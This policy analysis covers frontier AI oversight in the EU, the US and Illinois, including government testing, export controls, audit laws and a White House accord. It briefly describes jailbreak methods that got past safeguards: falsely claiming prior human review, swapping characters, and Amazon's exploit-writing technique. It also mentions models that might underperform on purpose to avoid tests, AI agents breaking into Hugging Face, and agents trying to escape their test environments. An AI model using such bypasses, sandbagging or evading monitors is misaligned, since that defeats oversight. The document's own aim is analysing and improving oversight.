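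The best argument for this flexibility is that nobody knows the right threshold. Researchers are still working out how a score on a harmless task relates to the chance of a real attack, and a threshold fixed in law could be out of date before the next model appears. Companies might also train their models to pass a fixed test. China's filing standard has exact pass marks, but its list of 31 risks does not name biological weapons or loss of control. The Code names both and requires companies to justify their decisions in writing, so the AI Office can compare frameworks and ask why one company accepts a risk that another rejects. The Code also requires state-of-the-art methods, so the standard of testing it demands rises as methods improve, without a new law.

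The Code's rules on responsibility are also meant to limit commercial pressure inside the company. A large provider can meet them partly by giving risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products, though that executive still works for a company that wants to release the model.

Part of the argument against flexibility is that a company gains the revenue from an early release, while most of the victims of an attack would be people who had no say in the decision. The company also chooses its tiers knowing roughly what its next model can do, and can revise them later if it explains why. In November, civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell told EU leaders in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They called for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and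 test results.

The flexible approach is reasonable while the science is this unsettled, but only if the AI Office is willing to reject tiers that are too lenient. It could begin by publishing the range of tiers that companies use for each of the four compulsory risks, without naming the companies, and requiring extra justification from any company at the lenient end. Officials could do this without knowing the ideal threshold. They would also need to repeat some of the companies' tests, since even a strict tier offers little protection if a weak test fails to detect that a model has reached it.

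## The United States: federal testing of frontier models before release

In the United States, government specialists test some of the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. Companies provide their models by agreement, and no federal law requires them to do so. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a second layer of classified testing for models that are good at hacking. Ten days later, his administration imposed export controls on an Anthropic model whose safeguards government testers had already examined, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers. Critics have since argued that the testing is not voluntary in practice.

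### What CAISI tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta also builds frontier models but was not among the five companies, although SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part.

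By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also provide for assessments after release, so these evaluations may not all have taken place before release.

CAISI focuses on capabilities and risks that matter for national security. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can tell whether a model that refuses to write attack code is unable to write it or is only prevented by its safeguards.

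The public learns little about the results. SecureWorld gives one example from CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic, in which testers could bypass the model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses. But NIST's announcement names none of the models tested and gives no scores. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The figure of 40 therefore shows how much testing CAISI has done, but not how often it found a problem or persuaded a company to delay a launch.

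CAISI is also in a weak position to give companies bad news. It has no permanent legal standing. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Later directors will know that the White House cares about their ties to particular companies.

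### The tests of Fable 5

More is known about one model that CAISI tested because its developer, Anthropic, published an account. Anthropic released the model in two forms on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests resembling dangerous hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

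In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

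Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes giving the same tasks to other models to see how much the technique added. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit.

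This is a sensible way to measure risk, because an alarming answer matters less if an attacker could get it elsewhere. But it covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, and the same technique might also have worked on harder tasks that weaker models cannot do. Anthropic concluded that it did not, but the company had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted its product back on sale.

The company also trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but gives no scores from the tests.

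A 99% block rate is less reassuring against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and Anthropic monitors accounts for misuse. The company adds that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

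Neither the government nor the industry had an agreed way to decide how serious such a finding was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many retries it takes to turn it into a real attack.
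- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain it.

Anthropic is drafting the scoring scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain. A common scale would give officials a better basis for decisions than instinct, but the companies writing it also make the products it would be used to assess.

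### What Executive Order 14409 adds

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the classified hacking benchmark and the voluntary framework for early access. Under the Federal Register text, a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the CISA director. If the model is covered and the developer agrees, the government gets access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get access next to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

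The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. A full 30 days would meet the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, but the window is "up to" 30 days, so a review could also last only a few days.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model would not become a covered model just because it could help someone make a biological weapon, though CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements. The law firm WilmerHale's note *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* points out that the earlier agreements did not include this classified evaluation by national security agencies.

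Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can only use companies' own thresholds to estimate where it might be. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model on the code of two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its own safety framework. The model would be covered by a government threshold based on finding bugs, but not by one based on complete attacks.

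The order's confidentiality rules mainly protect developers. Access to models must meet requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could allow them to withhold the reasons for a decision. The order does not require anyone to publish anything. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

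The order sets no penalty for a poor result. It provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the testing from existing budgets. OpenAI alone used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. Anthropic has offered the government staff and computing power for testing. This would help with the shortage but make the testers partly dependent on a company they test.

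### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework on time. On August 3, an official confirmed that it was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it.

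The little that is known about the policy's contents comes from leaks. Three people familiar with the policy said it would focus on the leading models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). It would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Even without an exemption for open models, a testing threshold based on capability alone would leave out today's weaker ones, and it would cover a dangerous one later. The case for an exemption is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, which holds only while they lag behind. A mistake with an open model is also harder to undo. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

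The White House had still not published the framework by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued the administration to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

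### Is it voluntary?

Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading the frontier-model section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. WilmerHale concluded on the day the order was signed that developers kept control over when to release their models. Lawyers argued in Just Security that the president could not have created a licensing scheme this way, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one and the courts would immediately stop any attempt. The argument that the scheme is a licence in practice depends on what officials did in the weeks after the signing.

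| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| June 26 | The department lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
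| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has given GPT-5.6 a "green light" for a broad launch |

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic through a letter rather than the order. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone's access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The department can impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

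Both grounds are open to challenge. Mayer Brown reports that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. Members of Congress have proposed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

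The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, who also wrote about the framework in October, makes the fullest case that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". He argues that the controls on Anthropic were a threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later showed the effect. OpenAI had planned an open launch. At the government's request, it instead gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

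OpenAI's wording was milder. It said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government and had accepted the limits as the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. It also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. If OpenAI had expected no consequences for refusing, it would have had less reason to think that a delay was the quickest way to launch.

Conner goes further than the events support when he describes the administration as punishing companies that do not comply with its requests. Anthropic had worked with government testers for weeks before it released Fable 5, and the controls followed Amazon's finding, not a refusal to take part. The administration may have had other motives, since the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

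"Licensing" also overstates what happened. A licence normally comes with published conditions, and a company that meets them can expect to stay in business. Taking part in the tests gave Anthropic no such protection. Its model had been on sale for three days when officials acted on evidence that, by Anthropic's account, they had given the company only verbally. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

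The events of June better fit what Axios' *AI+ Government* calls "shadow AI policy", a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The order leaves companies free to refuse the review, but the government has shown that it can cut off access to a model by other means, and no company can be sure when it will do so again. If a leading developer declined the review, released a powerful model and met no retaliation, that would be clearer evidence that companies are free to refuse. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement between Anthropic and the administration as a fragile truce.

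### How much needs to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests themselves classified. A company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid the covered label. Publishing the tests might also reveal weaknesses in real systems, or what American intelligence agencies know about them. Developers would be reluctant to share an unreleased model if its details might become public.

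None of this explains why the procedure is secret, since an attacker would learn nothing useful from how long a review takes, how a company can dispute the result or how officials choose trusted partners. In a September 9 letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, 28 groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but argued that it has a duty to disclose the review's standards, structure and operation.

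The groups also argued that secrecy favours the largest companies. Officials previewed the framework with selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, which Stan (2026) also criticised in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A large developer can plan its launch around the review, while a smaller rival may not learn that it needs one until its model is nearly ready. The objection is weaker for open-weight developers if the leaks about their exemption are accurate, but those developers cannot confirm the exemption or find out when it might end.

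The choice of trusted partners may matter more to most businesses than the tests do. A company that gets a powerful model weeks early can find and fix holes in its software before attackers have the same tool, and can also get ahead of its competitors. Conner gives a hypothetical political example, in which the government secretly gives early access to only one party's national committee before an election. Without published criteria, outsiders would struggle to detect even much less blatant favouritism.

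Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory carry out independent assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for their income. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

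This would be a good check on technical mistakes, without requiring anyone to publish the tests. It would do less to prevent political misuse, because the centres get much of their work from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and so are more independent of the companies than of the government. Published criteria and a right to challenge a decision in court would address political misuse more directly, but the order expressly creates no such right.

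### When a tested model changes

The order provides for access to a model before its release, but it does not require or invite developers to provide access again when they update a model that the NSA has already examined. The unpublished framework may fill this gap. CAISI's agreements allow assessments after release, but NIST has not announced what would trigger one.

CAISI did test a change to Fable 5, the new classifier, in June, but this was during negotiations over export controls, when Anthropic had a strong incentive to cooperate. Anthropic has since promised to share new safeguards that it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that the government can test them independently. It has also promised early access to new models, but only those that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Many small updates could add up to a large change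 without any one of them qualifying for early access.

Features added after a test can also make a model more capable. OpenAI reported that all three GPT-5.6 models got markedly better at hacking tasks when it let them reason for longer. It launched the series with a new setting for maximum reasoning and a mode that divides work among several agents. If a developer added such features to a model six months after the NSA had tested it, the old result could seriously understate what the model can do.

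For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had urged the White House in May to decide which developers to review instead of which models. A frontier system's abilities depend on the model, the software around it and the computing power it uses, and only the developer controls all three. A review of the developer could continue between launches, but it would be more intrusive and need more staff. It could also miss a newcomer that released its first powerful model before officials had added the company to their list.

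### Proposals in Congress

Several of those who disagree about June agree that Congress should write the rules. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process. Conner wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order already sets up the main component of a mandatory system, a government test that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

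Three proposals from late 2026 differ mainly in who would do the checking. None has become law.

The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could follow a model through development, which pre-release testing cannot do. This would be useful because some of the worst known incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, happened while companies were testing models internally. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's view of its products.

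**The MONITOR Act** would require approval before release, openly creating the kind of preclearance that the executive order disclaims. A company would at least know that it needed permission, and a statute could set out the criteria and the grounds for appeal. But approval times would depend heavily on the number of qualified reviewers. If each review took one team 30 days and companies submitted 40 models a year, the government would need four teams working all year (40 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.3) to prevent a growing queue that delayed models for reasons unrelated to their safety.

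The revised FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has bipartisan support, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to audits by independent verification organisations. OpenAI backed parts of the bill in September, its first support for a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Verification organisations could draw on specialists whom the government cannot hire and would face less pressure from the White House, but they would face more from AI companies if those companies chose and paid them.

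Other proposals are less closely tied to the order. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers security testing of frontier models. The leading developers may hire outside auditors before Congress passes any of these proposals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that the companies' nonbinding accord with the White House now has an end-of-December deadline for doing so.

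## Outside auditors for frontier developers: Illinois, California and the White House accord

Illinois is the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026, but they face no penalty if they don't.

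The Illinois bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It became law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

### The disclosure laws in California and New York

SB 315 adds audits to duties that California and New York had already created. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a large developer to publish a frontier framework, which explains how it identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. The table draws on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier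 AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

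The reasoning behind the California law is called "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that companies hold much of the technical expertise. So the state lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

Under the California and New York laws, a company's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks, but the company could comply by describing very little. Advocates pushed for stronger third-party requirements in both states without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The law firm Cooley sees Illinois's audit requirement as a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them demonstrate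 that it works.

Law firms disagree about the definitions in the New York law. Levi and colleagues report that it covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, and that it treats a risk as catastrophic at 100 casualties, while California and Illinois use 50. Latham & Watkins calls the definitions in all three laws materially identical. Levi and colleagues' figures match the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before amendments, so Latham & Watkins is probably describing the current law.

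### Who must hire an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies two thresholds. The first is met if a company trains, or has begun to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The second is met if the company and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large group from avoiding the audit by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary. A start-up that trains a frontier model but falls below the revenue threshold needs no framework or auditor, though it must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents.

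The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
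- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out most of the harms that Chinese regulators and the EU's high-risk rules address, such as a companion chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal user or software that discriminates against job applicants. It may also leave out some very large attacks, because a criminal who directs a model step by step in an attack on a power grid is providing human oversight. A company can still cover such attacks in its framework, and it would be odd to omit them, since federal testers concentrate on hacking.

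### How independent the auditor must be

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Act, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety.

These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts, such as an auditor owning shares in the developer or earning a bonus for a clean report, but ordinary commercial pressure remains. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from auditing a developer and $6 million from advising it on safety procedures. The advisory contract disqualifies the firm if the term is read broadly, but if only ownership counts, the firm may audit procedures it helped to write as long as its report discloses the conflict.

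The Act also sets no limit on how many years the same auditor can serve, and no waiting period before an auditor's staff can take jobs with the developer. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and such moves are likely in a field this small. Since working on the Carnegie report about California's law, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not evidence that the report was biased.

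Developers may struggle to find suitable auditors. Latham & Watkins expects the Act's requirements to shrink the pool considerably at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Joint teams of auditors and researchers are the obvious answer, and there are about 18 months between the Act's signing and the first audits to form them.

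### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

"Materials" clearly includes test records and minutes of release decisions. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the model, with or without its safeguards. An auditor who wants these will have to argue that they are necessary or write them into the contract. The limits on notes could also cause trouble later, since a reviewer can't check an auditor's conclusions without a record of the evidence. A developer could solve this by letting the auditor keep full notes in a secure room on site.

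The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. It must explain any material deviations, recommend any improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also disclose the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the names of the audit staff and any conflicts of interest.

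Section 10(d) requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, risks from internal use and misleading statements. Law firms commonly describe it as an audit of compliance with the Act, but the duty to report incidents is in Section 15 and whistleblower protections are in Section 20. An auditor would therefore check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but would not have to check whether it reported incidents to the state within 72 hours.

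### What a clean report leaves untested

Section 10 requires a company to comply with its own framework, so much of the audit compares what the company did with what it promised. Suppose a company promises in its framework that specialists will test how much every new model can help with biological weapons, and that a named executive will approve release only if the score is below a stated limit. The auditor can find the test records and check that the score was below the limit and that the executive signed before the release.

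None of this requires the auditor to repeat the test, ask whether the questions were hard enough or judge whether the limit makes sense. If the test was too easy to reveal a dangerous model, the company could still receive a clean report.

The arrangement also gives companies good reason to word their frameworks vaguely, since breaching a framework can lead to a fine. A company that promises 12 specific tests for each model breaks its promise if it skips any one of them, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is very hard to break.

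The Act partly limits this. A framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The frameworks are published, so anyone can compare them. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But an auditor has no clear ground for criticising a weak framework unless it is so vague that it no longer describes the company's approach.

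The audit is still useful, because without one nobody outside the company can tell whether it ran the tests in its framework. Commercial deadlines can lead to skipped tests or late signatures, which an auditor with the records can find. Cooley warns that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. That gives developers a reason to press for mild wording, but also to fix problems before the audit.

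### Redactions and fines

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

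Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too. The Attorney General may therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important passages. A separate clause exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, but the Act does not explain how.

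If a developer skips the audit, breaches its own framework or fails to report an incident, the fine can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. The smallest company that the audit duty covers has $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine would be 0.2% of its revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is at least 3%. A critical audit doesn't block a release in Illinois either, so its effect will depend largely on how customers, investors and journalists react to the published version.

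### Does the 10²⁶ threshold cover today's models?

The Illinois Senate Democrats gave ChatGPT and Claude as examples of the chatbots they had in mind when they announced that the governor had signed the law. But on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

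The Illinois law may still cover Anthropic. Its compute count includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications by the developer. If the original run took 7 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning took another 4 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would put the model over the threshold, even though neither stage would exceed it alone. Kaplan's statement puts most Claude models outside the definition only if Anthropic counted the same stages.

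The duty to hire an auditor also applies to the company as a whole. A single model above the threshold, even an unreleased one, would make Anthropic a frontier developer, even if most of its models were below it. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million.

The audit could still leave out some of a company's models, because the framework has to cover only its frontier models and transparency reports are due only for those. Anthropic could therefore be required to have an audit that excludes several of its most widely used models, unless it chose to include them in its framework.

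The definition also doesn't mention computation that a developer uses to produce training data. A company could train a very large model, use its answers to train a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. The smaller model might fall outside the definition that covers the large one, even if it had learned most of the large model's dangerous abilities.

California and New York use the same figure, so they have the same problem. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Illinois officials cannot do this, but they can recommend changes to the Act in a yearly report starting in 2029.

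Better training methods will widen the gap. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. Lowering the threshold would help for a while but would eventually bring in many harmless models. A power to designate unusually capable models would stay effective for longer, provided the state had people who could test them.

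### Who audits the auditors?

Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. The Act's fines apply only to developers, so a careless auditor risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but no penalty under the Act.

Bills in other states address this problem differently. California's SB 813 concerns standards for outside assessment, California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, and Virginia's HB 797 concerns a study. Standards would probably improve audit quality the most, because two auditors who apply the same criteria should reach similar conclusions about the same company. A registry would show which firms do this work, but customers might take a listing as an endorsement even if nobody had tested the firm's skills. A study is a reasonable first step while experience is so limited. None of these bills would bind an auditor working under the Illinois Act.

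In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) calls for minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent review of auditors' work. Avani Desai runs Schellman, an established audit firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from rules that favour experienced firms. Her proposals are still sensible, and they would resolve the problem of firms auditing their own advice.

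### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page accord on frontier models. Later reports list SpaceX in place of xAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

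The accord describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
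4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The external assessment could go further than the Illinois audit. The auditor is to check whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). For example, the auditor could instruct an AI agent to try to leave its test environment and see whether the company's monitors raise an alarm. This would be much better evidence than a document describing the monitors. However, the company decides what each control is intended to do, so a monitor designed to catch very little could pass easily.

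The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates that the White House then published:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
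| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Companies only have to hire the auditors by December 31, and they have no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor hired in December will start up to a month before the company settles the standards for its controls, and may be asked to help write them. The auditor would then be judging its own work, one of the conflicts Desai describes.

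Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. The companies and the White House also haven't defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. None of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

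A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. But from January 1, 2027, the Illinois Act will forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. For example, a large developer could face a fine in Illinois for falsely announcing that an outside auditor had approved its controls against biological weapons.

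The accord won't replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets a developer comply by following federal rules or guidance instead, but only those that require equivalent outside audits and incident reporting. The accord requires nothing, though its signatories accepted that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

Industry may write the missing definitions first. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body would have the necessary expertise and could agree on common criteria faster than Congress. But its members would be the companies that the auditors examine, so it would need outside members with real votes to be much of a check on them.

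### Yearly audits and monthly releases

OpenAI launched a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, and by September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a company would release four or five major models between yearly audits.

The delay can be longer than a year. Suppose an audit covers 2028, the auditor delivers the report at the end of March 2029, and the developer publishes it 30 days later. The public would learn in late April 2029 whether the developer had followed its procedures for a model it released in January 2028. By then the developer might have withdrawn the model. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor's report, so the delay could be even longer.

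Between audits, other events require the developer to publish or report something:

| Event | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | Before or at release |
| Material change to the framework | Publish the new version and the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Internal use of frontier models | Send the state a summary of any risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
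| Critical safety incident | Report it to the state | Within 72 hours, with a 24-hour warning to an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger |

None of these events triggers a new audit. The developer also explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it has considerable freedom to treat a series of updates as minor.

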